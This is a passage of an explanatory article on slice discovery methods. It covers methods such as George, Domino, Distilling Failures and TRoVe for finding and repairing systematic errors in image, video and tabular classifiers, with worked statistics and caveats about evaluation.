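A precise description still matters. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and found that many of the results merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and agreed with most of the results after changing the description.

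GH-ESD, the method for object detectors, also scores every object against a description, including those the detector got right. Zhang and colleagues look for errors that rise with the score, because a high error rate in a group can come from poor grouping. GH-ESD sorts the objects by score, fits a straight line to one stretch of the list after another, and keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This uses more information than a single cut-off, but the steepest of many slopes can be steep by chance, and a stretch can contain as few as five objects, so the description still needs a test on fresh data.

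### Asking a person about a few examples

Some concepts are hard to put into words but easy to recognise. Active slice discovery, which a different group led by Minhui Zhang proposed in November 2025, relies on a person's judgement instead of a written description:

1. A person marks a few examples as belonging to the slice or not.
2. A small classifier learns to predict slice membership from these answers.
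3. The algorithm finds the examples on which this classifier is least certain and asks the person about them.
4. The classifier learns from the new answers, and the process repeats.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using existing slice labels instead of a live annotator. For a slice called "disagree", the best setup predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the 12,504 available labels. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is, because always answering "no" would be 85% accurate if the slice contained 15% of the comments. Slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", were generally easier to learn, probably because their comments use similar words.

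A developer can run the membership classifier without knowing whether the toxicity model was right, so it could add the correctly classified comments that a discovered slice leaves out. The experiment measured only how well the classifier predicted membership, not whether the toxicity model did worse on the completed slices. A developer would need a separate random sample to measure that, because the algorithm deliberately selects uncertain comments for labeling.

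### Choosing the attributes in advance

A developer can avoid unexplained groups by deciding which characteristics to examine before looking at the errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conditions in which a system must work safely. For pedestrian detection, these include age, clothing colour and whether something partly hides the person. CLIP labels every image with these attributes, and a search program finds attributes, or pairs of attributes, with unusually high error rates.

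CLIP makes labelling mistakes, which blur the differences between groups. The method corrects for this with a formula. Let $a$ be the model's error rate on images that CLIP labels as having an attribute and $b$ its error rate on the rest. Let $p$ be the share of the positive labels that are right and $q$ the share of the negative labels that are right. The estimated error rate on images that really have the attribute is

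$$\frac{aq - b(1-p)}{p+q-1}$$

Suppose a model fails on 50% of the people with hats and 5% of the people without. If 60% of CLIP's "hat" labels and 98% of its "no hat" labels are right, the observed error rates are 32% and 5.9%. The formula recovers the true 50%. It assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. They estimate $p$ and $q$ by checking 60 images per attribute.

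In the main test, a general image classifier had to recognise that the celebrities in CelebA were people. It often labelled them "artifact" instead, probably because it focused on their hats. The error rate for women with hats was 69% when measured with CelebA's own attribute labels and 38% with CLIP's labels. The correction raised the CLIP estimate to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% against a true rate of 51%. Still, the method's top seven slices included the six worst by CelebA's labels.

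The top slices from Domino, Spotlight and Distilling Failures overlapped little with the worst attribute pairs. Spotlight's top slice had an error rate of 92%, higher than that of any of those pairs, but Gannamaneni and colleagues could not easily tell what its images had in common. Spotlight may have found a weakness outside the listed attributes or just collected unrelated errors.

That uncertainty comes with an open-ended search, but a fixed list of attributes misses any weakness tied to an attribute that nobody thought to include, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. A list with age, sex and camera position, for example, would not have revealed the chest-drain problem. Developers who use a fixed list also still need to correct for multiple tests, since nine yes-or-no attributes already give 162 slices with one or two conditions.

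### Testing one suspected pattern

A developer who suspects that a classifier misses giraffes near zebras could proceed as follows:

1. Write a description that another person could apply, with rules for borderline cases, such as whether a distant zebra counts.
2. Decide what to compare the group with, usually other examples of the same class, and how large a gap would matter.
3. Take labelled images that played no part in training the classifier or finding the pattern.
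4. Mark which images match the description without looking at the classifier's predictions. If a model does the marking, check some of the images it rejected as well as those it accepted.
5. Compare the error rates on matching and non-matching images, and calculate the uncertainty.
6. Use a stricter threshold if this is one of several patterns under test.
7. If the gap holds up, check whether another feature could explain it, for example by comparing only photos in which the giraffes are about the same size.

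Suppose the fresh data has 80 photos with zebras, of which the classifier misses 24 (30%), and 320 without, of which it misses 48 (15%). With error rates $e_1$ and $e_0$ on groups of $n_1$ and $n_0$ images, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e_1(1-e_1)}{n_1}+\frac{e_0(1-e_0)}{n_0}} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 26 points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The classifier very probably does worse when there is a zebra, but the gap could be above or below ten points. With four times as many photos and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 20 points.

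## How do developers use the error patterns before deployment?

Once a pattern holds up on fresh data, what the developer does about it depends on why the classifier fails. Yu and colleagues found a weakness in an object detector trained on driving scenes. Its average precision, a score that falls with both missed objects and false detections, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall but 53.8% in the slice their method returned. For traffic lights, it was 69.2% overall and 57.3% in the slice. The images sampled from both slices were all night scenes.

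The right fix depends on why the detector misses pedestrians at night. Collecting more night photos should help if the training data had too few of them. It would do little if annotators had overlooked pedestrians in the dark, because new photos with the same labelling mistakes would also train the detector to miss them. If the camera recorded only black where the pedestrian stood, no retraining would help.

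### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | How many training examples match the description | Collect more, or give the existing ones more weight |
| Label errors | Whether the class labels in a sample of the slice are right | Correct the labels, then retrain and retest |
| Misleading correlation | Whether the errors occur where a feature and its usual class come apart | Add examples that break the correlation, or retrain so that the classifier relies on it less |
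| Inherently hard task | Whether errors persist even after training with more weight on the slice | Restrict use, change the decision threshold or obtain better inputs |

Developers can make a classifier worse by responding to an error pattern in the wrong way. For example, giving extra weight to a mislabelled slice pushes the classifier to reproduce the wrong labels. This can happen because slice discovery methods search for high losses, which label errors produce. When Yu and colleagues examined people labelled "not blond" in CelebA, both Domino and a simple ranking by loss identified women whose hair was blond.

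Sohoni and colleagues suggest using George's clusters to find mislabelled training images. A developer can check a few typical examples from each cluster, which takes much less time than checking every image. A developer with a small set of reliably labelled examples can also see which clusters those examples fall into. Very few should fall into a cluster of mostly mislabelled images.

Label errors are a familiar problem in the car industry. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a case study of several organisations, describes annotation as one of the most expensive and error-prone parts of building systems that detect objects around a car. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, most of whom work for the truck maker Traton, address errors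 in the boxes that mark where objects are.

For an inherently hard slice, the developer can have a person check every case or change the threshold score at which the classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms, and it doesn't change how well the classifier tells positive cases from negative ones. Sohoni and colleagues recommended different thresholds for different clusters of skin lesions. But George divides examples by class before clustering them, so a clinic can't assign a new lesion to a cluster before knowing whether it is benign. A separate threshold is practical only if someone can recognise the slice from the image, as with a coloured patch or a chest drain.

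### Retraining on George's clusters

George's second stage is a repair. It trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters in place of subgroup labels. The training minimises the average loss of the worst cluster:

$$\min_f \; \max_{c} \; \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \text{ in } c} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $c$ is a cluster with $n_c$ training examples, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example.

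Consider 95 common examples with a loss of 0.2 each and 5 rare ones with a loss of 1.0. The average loss is

$$\frac{95 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 1.0}{100} = 0.24$$

but the worst-group loss is 1.0. Now imagine a change to the network that halves the loss on the rare examples to 0.5 and raises the loss on the common ones to 0.25. The average rises to about 0.26, so standard training would reject the change. The worst-group loss falls to 0.5, so group DRO would accept it.

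This also helps explain why George's impure clusters can be useful. In the Waterbirds training set, water-birds on land make up about 1% of the images but 19% of the cluster that matches them best. If that cluster has the highest loss, the group DRO objective is that cluster's average loss, so these birds carry 19% of the weight, compared with about 1% in standard training.

### How much the retraining helped

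George improved worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets that Sohoni and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, George | Worst group, true subgroup labels | Overall, standard training | Overall, George |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | about 91% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
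| Handwritten digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The Waterbirds figure for true labels is an estimate from the average results. Across the four datasets, George cut the worst-group error rate by an average of 22%, and group DRO with true labels cut it by 51%.

On Waterbirds, George raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.9 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 16 extra errors per 1,000 images. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The developer of a medical screening tool might accept it, but only if the extra errors are less serious than the ones the retraining prevents.

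The comparison with standard training isn't entirely fair, because the group DRO runs on Waterbirds and CelebA also used a much stronger penalty on large weights. Sohoni and colleagues therefore ran two more baselines with the same penalty, one using the classes as groups and the other using random groups within each class. On CelebA, George with the classifier's own features did poorly even compared with these baselines, so its 13-point gain there is weak evidence that the clusters helped. The much larger gain from BiT's clusters is more convincing.

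George found a real weakness in the skin lesion classifier, but retraining with reweighting did not fix it. AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.912 for benign images without a coloured patch and was almost unchanged for benign lesions that had needed a biopsy (0.875 to 0.876). Overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. Even with the true patch labels, retraining barely reduced the loss on patch-free training images.

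A developer without subgroup labels can't compute the worst-group figures in the table and has to judge the repair by accuracy on the worst cluster. On CelebA, this rose by 14.1 points, close to the 13.4-point gain on the worst true subgroup. On Waterbirds, it rose by only 1.5 points, from 76.8% to 78.3%, while accuracy on the worst true subgroup rose by 12.9 points. Worst-cluster accuracy therefore improved along with worst-subgroup accuracy on both datasets, but it underestimated the size of the gain on Waterbirds.

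Training two networks and clustering the examples takes two to three times as long as ordinary training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues stopped training the second network early and got over 70% of the improvement in 1.3 times the ordinary training time.

### Choosing which version to keep

During training, a developer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, and usually keeps the one with the highest overall accuracy on the validation set. George instead keeps the one with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster. For example, it would choose a checkpoint with 95% overall accuracy and 78% accuracy on its worst cluster over one with 97% and 70%.

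This choice had a large effect on Waterbirds. The validation set contains equal numbers of water-birds on land and on water, but Sohoni and colleagues normally gave the rare combinations less weight so that the scores reflected the training mix. They also tried counting every bird equally, and choosing the checkpoint by the true worst-group accuracy, which requires subgroup labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set:

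| Score used to choose the checkpoint | Standard training | George |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (standard) or worst-cluster accuracy (George), training mix | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| The same scores, every bird counted equally | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| True worst-group accuracy | 68.8% | 83.8% |

George still led by 15 points when both methods used the true score, so its advantage did not come only from choosing a better checkpoint. Counting every bird equally brought George within half a point of the result with true labels, because the rare birds then made up more of their cluster and the cluster's accuracy tracked their accuracy more closely. More varied validation data can therefore help developers choose a checkpoint and interpret the clusters. On the handwritten digits, counting every image equally made no difference.

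### A guarantee under strong assumptions

Theorem 1 in Sohoni and colleagues' paper states how fast training on estimated subgroups approaches the best possible worst-group loss. If $\hat f$ is the classifier that minimises the estimated worst-group loss on $n$ training examples, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{robust}}(\hat f) - \min_f R_{\text{robust}}(f) \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{1/n}\right)$$

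where $R_{\text{robust}}$ is the true worst-group loss. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from these, four times as much data halves the bound on the gap between $\hat f$ and the best available classifier, as it would with the true labels.

The theorem requires that each subgroup have a distinct Gaussian distribution, that the underlying features be available, that the loss and the classifier change smoothly enough, and that the classifier's parameters stay within fixed limits. The proof uses a particular algorithm to estimate the Gaussians and gives each example a probability of belonging to each subgroup, while George's experiments assigned each example to one cluster.

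Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem bounds only the gap from the best available classifier. If every classifier of that type does badly on a subgroup, the subgroup's loss can stay high even as the gap shrinks to zero.

### Adding real images along the failure direction

Distilling Failures offers several repairs that use the SVM for each class, which ranks images from hard to easy. In the first, Jain and colleagues score a pool of unused images and add those with the most negative decision values to the training set. The developer needs to know each image's class to pick the right SVM, but not its subgroup.

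They tested this on the version of CIFAR-100 with one depleted subclass per broad class, adding 100 images per broad class, 2,000 in all, to a training set of about 17,000. Selection by the SVM improved accuracy on the depleted subclasses more than selection by the classifier's confidence or at random. It also gave slightly better overall accuracy:

| Images added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
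| Random | 71.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 71.6% |
| Most negative SVM values | 72.0% |

Any 2,000 additional images would probably help, and the random baseline accounts for 1.6 of the 2.4 points gained overall. The choice of images therefore contributed at most a third of that gain, and it mainly helped the rare subclasses.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, replacing the labelled subgroup with the test images closest to each class's hard caption. The SVM's selection again helped these images most, on average over ten runs. This result is less independent than the CIFAR-100 result because the SVM supplied both the added images and the caption that defined the test group.

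### Giving hard examples more weight

A developer with no additional images can give the existing hard ones more weight. Jain and colleagues ran the SVMs on the CelebA training images and doubled the loss of every image they flagged as a likely mistake. The classifier's confidence could not have guided this choice, because it was high for every training image. For comparison, they also doubled the weight of every young man and old woman, using the dataset's own labels:

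| Group | Standard training | SVM-flagged images doubled | True rare groups doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| Overall | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

Repairing the classifier with the SVM's flags helped the rare groups nearly as much as using the true labels, and it harmed the common groups less. But both repairs were weak. After the SVM-based repair, the classifier was still more than 30 points less accurate on each rare group than on the common group of the same age.

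Jain and colleagues call the version with true labels optimal, but they fixed the weight on the rare combinations at two. The common combinations outnumbered the rare ones four to one, so this still left an imbalance of two to one. Reweighting may also have little effect once a network has memorised its training data, because the loss on every training example is then close to zero.

Whether these fixes help also depends on the cause of the errors. In a test on handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to their class, the same upweighting improved accuracy, and it helped more as the clue became more common in training. Jain and colleagues expected neither upweighting nor extra images to help with photos that had added noise, because the noise made the photos harder to recognise but was not a shortcut, and the photos did not show an underrepresented kind of object.

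### Training on synthetic images

An image generator can supply examples that the developer cannot find. For CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues gave each class's hard caption to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and made 100 images per class. They added these to the original training set and retrained only the network's last layer.

Distilling Failures also generated images from the general caption ("a photo of a cat") and the easy caption ("a photo of a cat inside"). On real test images that resembled the hard caption, training on hard synthetic images helped more than training on general ones. On easy test images, training on easy synthetic images had no advantage over training on general ones. The benefit seems to come from targeting the weakness, not just from adding more images.

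Overall accuracy fell slightly with all three kinds of caption, from 79.1% to 78.5% for easy, 78.4% for general and 77.8% for hard. Synthetic images may differ from real photos in ways that make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. A wrong caption would also produce images of the wrong thing, so a developer should test the pattern before generating hundreds of examples.

### Repairs with newer methods

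Zhang and colleagues used GH-ESD, their method for object detectors, to test a repair for one known pattern, bicycles partly hidden by a person. They scored the images in the COCO training set by how well their bicycles fitted this description, then retrained a detector with a version of group DRO that gave the best matches more weight. As a control, they gave the same detector extra training on all the bicycle images without reweighting:

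| Bicycle detector | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Extra training on all bicycle images | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Extra training with more weight on the slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The control shows that extra training explains only about 1.4 of the 6.4 points of added precision. These scores cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from partly hidden ones.

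The GH-ESD paper also compares slices from several methods as a basis for repair. For Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD, the team retrained the classifier's last layer on examples that did and did not resemble the discovered slices. For LADDER, which uses a language model to find slices, they followed its own procedure of training several classifiers and combining them. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs:

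| Source of the slices | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| LADDER | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% |

The differences on Waterbirds are no larger than the variation between runs. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS both had a precision-at-10 of 0.9, yet the repair based on FACTS was almost 23 points worse than the one based on Domino. Ten well-chosen examples are enough for a person to recognise a pattern, but retraining uses many more, and precision-at-10 doesn't measure how accurately a method selects the rest.

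Slice discovery is often unnecessary for tabular data, because the columns already name many possible subgroups. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov, 2024) compared two repairs on public bank and census data. One gave more weight to rows where a network failed to reconstruct a missing value, and the other balanced the training data so that each category, such as each occupation, was equally represented. Balancing worked better, improving AUC over standard training by 14% on the bank data and 25% on the census data. These figures measure performance on all rows, so they don't show whether the weakest group improved.

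Developers need to search for errors again after repairing a model, because its largest weakness may now be a different one. For this reason, *AIA²*, a method for text models, updates its slices repeatedly during training. *HiBug2* also treats finding and repairing errors as one loop, which it compares to failure analysis in engineering.

### Use by development teams

Most of this evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods on public datasets. These researchers include Zhang and colleagues, who work at Apple, and Ghosh, who did the work on tabular data during an internship at Amazon. Neither paper reports that the company used the method on a product.

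The closest thing to documented practice comes from research on driving systems. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Bosch, built a tool that groups an object detector's mistakes by the appearance of each object and its surroundings. Language models then suggest an explanation for each group. Six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance and self-driving systems, none of whom had seen the tool before, tried it for half an hour each. They examined detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs that had been trained on public photos.

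Many of the participants' observations were about labels. One participant saw that the detector had found cars in a group of airport photos that the annotators had missed. Another set aside images of trucks labelled as cars so that someone could correct the labels. A third suspected that annotators had been inconsistent about whether couches counted as chairs. One participant also noticed a group the algorithm had not reported, people with horses, and added it by hand.

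The study also shows how easily a user can over-interpret a small slice. One participant searched for cars in snow and made a group of 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The tool reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only 3 correct detections. But the search covered only the detector's mistakes, and the tool then added correct detections that looked very similar to them. It could easily have left out many cars in snow that the detector had found, so these figures do not show that snow lowers accuracy.

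Yan and colleagues then used eight of the slices to improve the person detector. They selected training images that resembled each slice and trained the detector on them for one more round:

| Images in the extra round | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No extra round | 75.4% |
| Original training set | 72.7% |
| Images that look like the slices | 78.8% |
| Images that match the slices' descriptions | 78.5% |

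Training on the targeted images improved the detector, while another round on the original data made it worse. But the team chose the targeted images for their resemblance to validation images and then measured the result on the validation images, which favours the versions of the detector trained on targeted images. The improvement still has to be tested on fresh data.

In medical imaging, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes the standard approach as comparing groups defined by recorded attributes. That approach would have missed the chest-drain problem. One of the researchers behind *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* founded and directs a company that trades as Aival. This is a sign of commercial interest in more open-ended searches, but it doesn't show that hospitals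 or manufacturers use slice discovery before releasing a product.

### When a search finds nothing

A developer may run one of these tools, find no error slice and conclude that the classifier is safe to release. Domino warns about this false sense of security.

The validation set may not contain the failing cases at all. If a certain kind of image makes up one in 1,000 of those the classifier will meet in use, a random validation set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of including none:

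$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

An evaluation set of 5,000 examples would contain about five such cases. Even if the classifier failed on three of them, an algorithm could rarely pick out a slice from so few errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss failures that are underrepresented in the evaluation data, and that automatically generated descriptions may not cover every possibility.

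The embedding can also hide systematic errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training encourages networks to ignore differences that don't affect the correct answer, such as a scanner's settings. If those differences still cause errors, clustering the network's features may not separate the affected images. Sohoni and colleagues' argument about accuracy gaps implies that their features must differ at least a little from those of other images, but the difference may be too small for a clustering algorithm to find.

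Developers therefore also need to test the classifier on a representative sample of images from the places where they plan to use it. The sample must include enough cases from each group known to matter. For example, if a detector finds the collapsed lung in all 60 patients in a random sample of those with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. If the sample has only ten such patients, a detector that finds every case in it could still miss a quarter of such cases overall.

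## Why do these methods do worse on video and other image sequences?

George, Domino and Distilling Failures are non-temporal methods, meaning they represent each input with a single embedding. This works well for a photo, but in a video the cause of an error may be visible in only a few frames. A single embedding can obscure that detail, and it can't show which frames matter.

### Why brain-wave recordings were not a problem

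Domino's test on brain-wave (EEG) recordings, which change over time, only seems to be an exception, because Eyuboglu and colleagues treated each 12-second recording as one item. The embedding reduced each recording's 45,600 measurements (200 per second from each of 19 electrodes) to a single list of 128 numbers. Domino's precision-at-10 with simulated classifiers, 0.697 with text-trained embeddings and 0.532 without, came from these embeddings of whole recordings.

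"Non-temporal" describes how a method handles its data, which may still have a time dimension. One embedding was probably enough to find slices such as young patients, because a patient's age is the same throughout the recording. The test doesn't show that Domino could find an error caused by, say, half a second of interference from a loose electrode.

### How a cue gets lost

Varma and colleagues found that VideoCLIP-XL, a model that matches videos with text, often labelled videos of people swinging on something as "climbing tree" when trees were visible. They call this a static feature bias because the model relies on something visible in a still image instead of on the movement.

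The trees may appear in only part of the video. A simple way to represent a video is to average the embeddings of its frames. Suppose one number in each embedding is 1 if the frame shows trees and 0 if it doesn't. If trees appear in two of eight frames, the average is 0.25. Other differences between videos, such as the lighting or the number of people, can easily outweigh a signal this weak. Video models usually combine frames in more complicated ways, which may preserve more of the signal, but a method that receives only the combined embedding still can't identify which frames show trees.

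### How TRoVe searches single frames

Varma and colleagues designed TRoVe, published in December 2025, to find these cues. It needs a trained video model and validation videos with class labels, but no labels for individual frames. It has three steps.

To cluster the frames, TRoVe repeats each one to make a still video of the original length. It embeds this video with the model's own vision network, then clusters the embeddings of all the frames. One cluster might contain frames with trees.

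**Measure the drop in accuracy.** For each cluster $C$ and class $y$, TRoVe compares the videos of that class that have at least one frame in the cluster with those that have none:

$$\text{ECS}_C^y = \text{acc}_{\neg C}^y - \text{acc}_C^y$$

Here $\text{acc}_C^y$ is the model's accuracy on the videos with a frame in the cluster, and $\text{acc}_{\neg C}^y$ is its accuracy on the others. The result is the error contribution score.

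**Measure confidence on a still frame.** TRoVe takes the cluster's frames from misclassified videos of class $y$ and runs the model on a still video of each one. The static bias score is the average probability that the model gives to the same wrong label as before:

$$\text{SBS}_C^y = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{I_i \in C_{\text{wrong}}} P(\hat y_i \mid I_i, I_i, \dots, I_i)$$

$C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the set of these frames, and $\hat y_i$ is the wrong label the model gave to the video containing frame $I_i$. A still video contains no movement, so a confident prediction must come from what the frame shows.

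TRoVe ranks the clusters by the sum of the two scores. Suppose 100 validation videos show someone swinging on something, and 40 of them have a frame in the tree cluster. The model classifies 24 of those 40 correctly (60%) and 48 of the other 60 (80%), so the error contribution score is 0.20. TRoVe then makes still videos from the tree frames of the 16 misclassified videos. If the model gives these still videos the same wrong labels it gave the originals, with an average probability of 0.5, the other score is 0.50 and the total is 0.70.

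The accuracy drop alone could come from another difference between the two sets of videos, such as how far away the person is. The second score shows that the model can reach the same wrong answer without any movement. But TRoVe doesn't remove the trees from a frame to see whether the answer changes, so another object that often appears with trees could still be responsible.

### A test with moving circles

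Varma and colleagues tested TRoVe on models with planted cues, much as Domino's benchmark used planted slices. Each sequence had two, three, five or ten images of a small blue circle on a black background, and the model had to classify the circle's movement as north, south, east or west. The team added a red cue to most of the "moving south" sequences and few of the others. The cue was a red background, an added red square or a red circle in place of the blue one. A model could then learn to associate red with southward movement and misclassify other sequences that contained red.

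They kept only the settings where the task required several images and accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on sequences with the planted cue for at least one direction. This left 101 models: 42 with a planted background, 46 with an object and 13 with a colour.

The methods had to rank images for the affected direction. The score was precision-at-10, the fraction of the top 10 images that showed the planted cue. The "confidence" method ranks images by the model's confidence on each one alone.

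| Method | Background | Object | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.7% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| George | 45.5% | 45.0% | 46.2% |
| Domino | 48.6% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| Distilling Failures | 62.9% | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Confidence | 61.0% | 97.8% | 58.5% |
| TRoVe | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

TRoVe did best overall, but ranking by confidence did equally well on planted objects. Both of TRoVe's scores contributed to its result. Across all models, its precision-at-10 was 99.1% with both scores and 76.2% with the static bias score alone.

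### How fair the comparison was

The three older methods were at a disadvantage because they rank whole sequences. Varma and colleagues turned these rankings into a list of images by listing the highest-ranked sequence's images in time order, then the next sequence's, and so on. They call this adaptation naive.

Suppose each sequence has five images, two of which have a red background. A method that ranks the failing sequences perfectly would fill the first ten places with all the images from two of those sequences. Only four of the ten images would have a red background, so the method would score 40%.

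The published breakdown of the 101 models lets us estimate this limit. The cue appeared in 20–49% of each sequence's images for 25 models, in 50–79% for 38 and in 80–100% for the other 38. A perfect ranking of sequences would therefore have scored between 54% and 79% on average. Distilling Failures averaged about 63%, so it may have ranked the sequences almost perfectly. George averaged 45%, which is too low for the order of the images to be the only problem. Domino's average of 52% is just below the range.

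The experiment therefore shows only that these methods lack frame-level detail. They may still be able to flag failing sequences, and a list of those may be enough for a developer. Anyone who looked through ten short sequences would probably notice a red background that appeared in some images of each. The cue would be much harder to notice in long videos, where it may be on screen for a second or two among many other objects.

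A fairer test would give the older methods single frames too. The closest evidence comes from still images. In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) trained 654 image models with planted shortcuts, such as a red rectangle that usually appeared with the digit nine. They gave George, Domino and Distilling Failures separate regions of each image and checked whether the ten highest-ranked regions contained the planted feature. The three methods scored between 17% and 20%, slightly below the 21% for a random ranking. RaVL, which was designed to work on regions, scored 62%.

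This suggests that splitting an input into smaller pieces isn't enough to make the older methods work. But the test also favoured methods that find the planted feature over methods that find the model's failures. A model that associates red rectangles with nines will miss nines without a rectangle. A method that looks for failures may correctly return those nines, but the test counts them as wrong because their regions don't contain the planted feature. This may be why Distilling Failures fell to 1.5% on the models with the strongest shortcuts, far below the random order's 12.5%.

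TRoVe's results also come from favourable conditions. The planted cues were bright red, the backgrounds were otherwise plain, and every cue was of the kind TRoVe is designed to find.

### What TRoVe found in real models

Varma and colleagues then ran TRoVe on six video models, using eight frames per video from Kinetics400, a dataset covering 400 human actions. TRoVe reported 36 to 116 static feature biases per model. To check some of these, a person named what the frames in a cluster had in common, and an object detector marked which frames in the affected class contained it.

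VideoCLIP-XL was 16.7 points less accurate on "swinging on something" when trees were visible. It was also 15.4 points less accurate on "sticking tongue out" when the video showed a baby, and its wrong answers included "baby waking up" and "carrying baby".

The evidence from still frames was weaker for trees, because the model was almost as confident on frames without them. On still videos of frames with trees, it gave its top label an average probability of about 43%, only 3 percentage points higher than on frames without trees. Both averages were far above the 0.25% expected by chance.

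Some apparent errors may be problems with the labels. Another model, ViCLIP-L, often classified videos of somersaults at swimming pools as "springboard diving" or "jumping into pool". Varma and colleagues point out that these answers aren't necessarily wrong.

TRoVe also found a pattern of errors in BioViL-T, a model that compares two chest X-rays to judge whether a patient's pneumonia is improving or worsening. On patients who were improving, the model was 16.7 points less accurate when the X-rays showed signs of severe illness, such as medical devices or cloudy areas in both lungs. An X-ray can look bad even if the previous one looked worse, so a model that relies on one image can miss the improvement.

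### Repairing the video models

The repair changes the text prompts that the model compares with a video and leaves the model unchanged. The model embeds a prompt for each label, such as "a video of a person climbing tree", and chooses the label whose prompt embedding is closest to the video's embedding. For each problematic cluster, Varma and colleagues used a method called CoOp to learn prompts that worked better on validation videos with a frame in that cluster. The model then uses the learned prompts for new videos with a frame in the cluster and the ordinary prompts for all others.

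The test used videos containing any of the top 20 cues for each model. The table shows how often the correct label was among the model's first five choices. "Affected actions" are videos whose correct label is the one the cue makes harder to recognise.

| Model | Affected actions, before | After | All videos with a cue, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
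| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% | 95.8% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% | 96.9% | 77.1% | 80.7% |

The gains on the affected actions are large, but they were measured on fewer than 100 videos per model, and the repair can lower accuracy on other videos. For VideoCLIP-XL, 669 videos contained a cue, and 89 of these showed affected actions. The repair raised the number of correct first choices from 16 to 55 on those 89 videos but lowered it from 352 to 327 on the other 580. The new prompts may have made the model choose the affected label too often when the cue was present. By the same measure, ViCLIP-B also improved on its other videos, and ViCLIP-L showed no net change on them.

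It's also unclear how much of the gain depended on finding the right cues, because the test has no control that learns prompts from randomly chosen videos. This is a serious concern because the same repair also helped on another dataset, Something-Something V2, whose designers chose actions that a single frame should not reveal, such as "pushing something from left to right". Varma and colleagues therefore attribute VideoCLIP-XL's poor performance there mainly to general limits in its reasoning, not to static cues, yet the repair raised accuracy on the affected actions from 7.3% to 97.6%. Learning prompts from labelled examples probably helps for reasons unrelated to static cues.

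### Errors that a single frame cannot explain

TRoVe looks for a cue that misleads the model, but a model can also fail because it doesn't use a frame it needed. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) looks for sets of frames that are enough to produce a particular prediction. In one example, a person pretends to put an object in a backpack. The model doesn't use the moment when the person takes it out again, and classifies the action as genuine. No object in the scene is misleading, so a search for static cues could easily miss the problem.

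Developers can test whether a model uses movement. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DyBench, a set of paired videos that show the same scene and objects but differ in one thing that happens. For example, a drawer opens in one video and closes in the other. A model that relies on a single frame will tend to give the same answer for both, and it gets credit only if both answers are right. DyBench can reveal that a model depends on static content, but a developer would still need a method like TRoVe to find out which content.

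*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) instead groups recordings of robot and self-driving car failures. Each recording includes the moments before and after the failure, so it keeps the order of events, which a single frame can't show. The aim is to give each group a name and description, such as rear-end collisions caused by following too closely. Each group's reported frequency is its share of the failures, so it doesn't measure, for example, how likely following too closely is to cause a collision.
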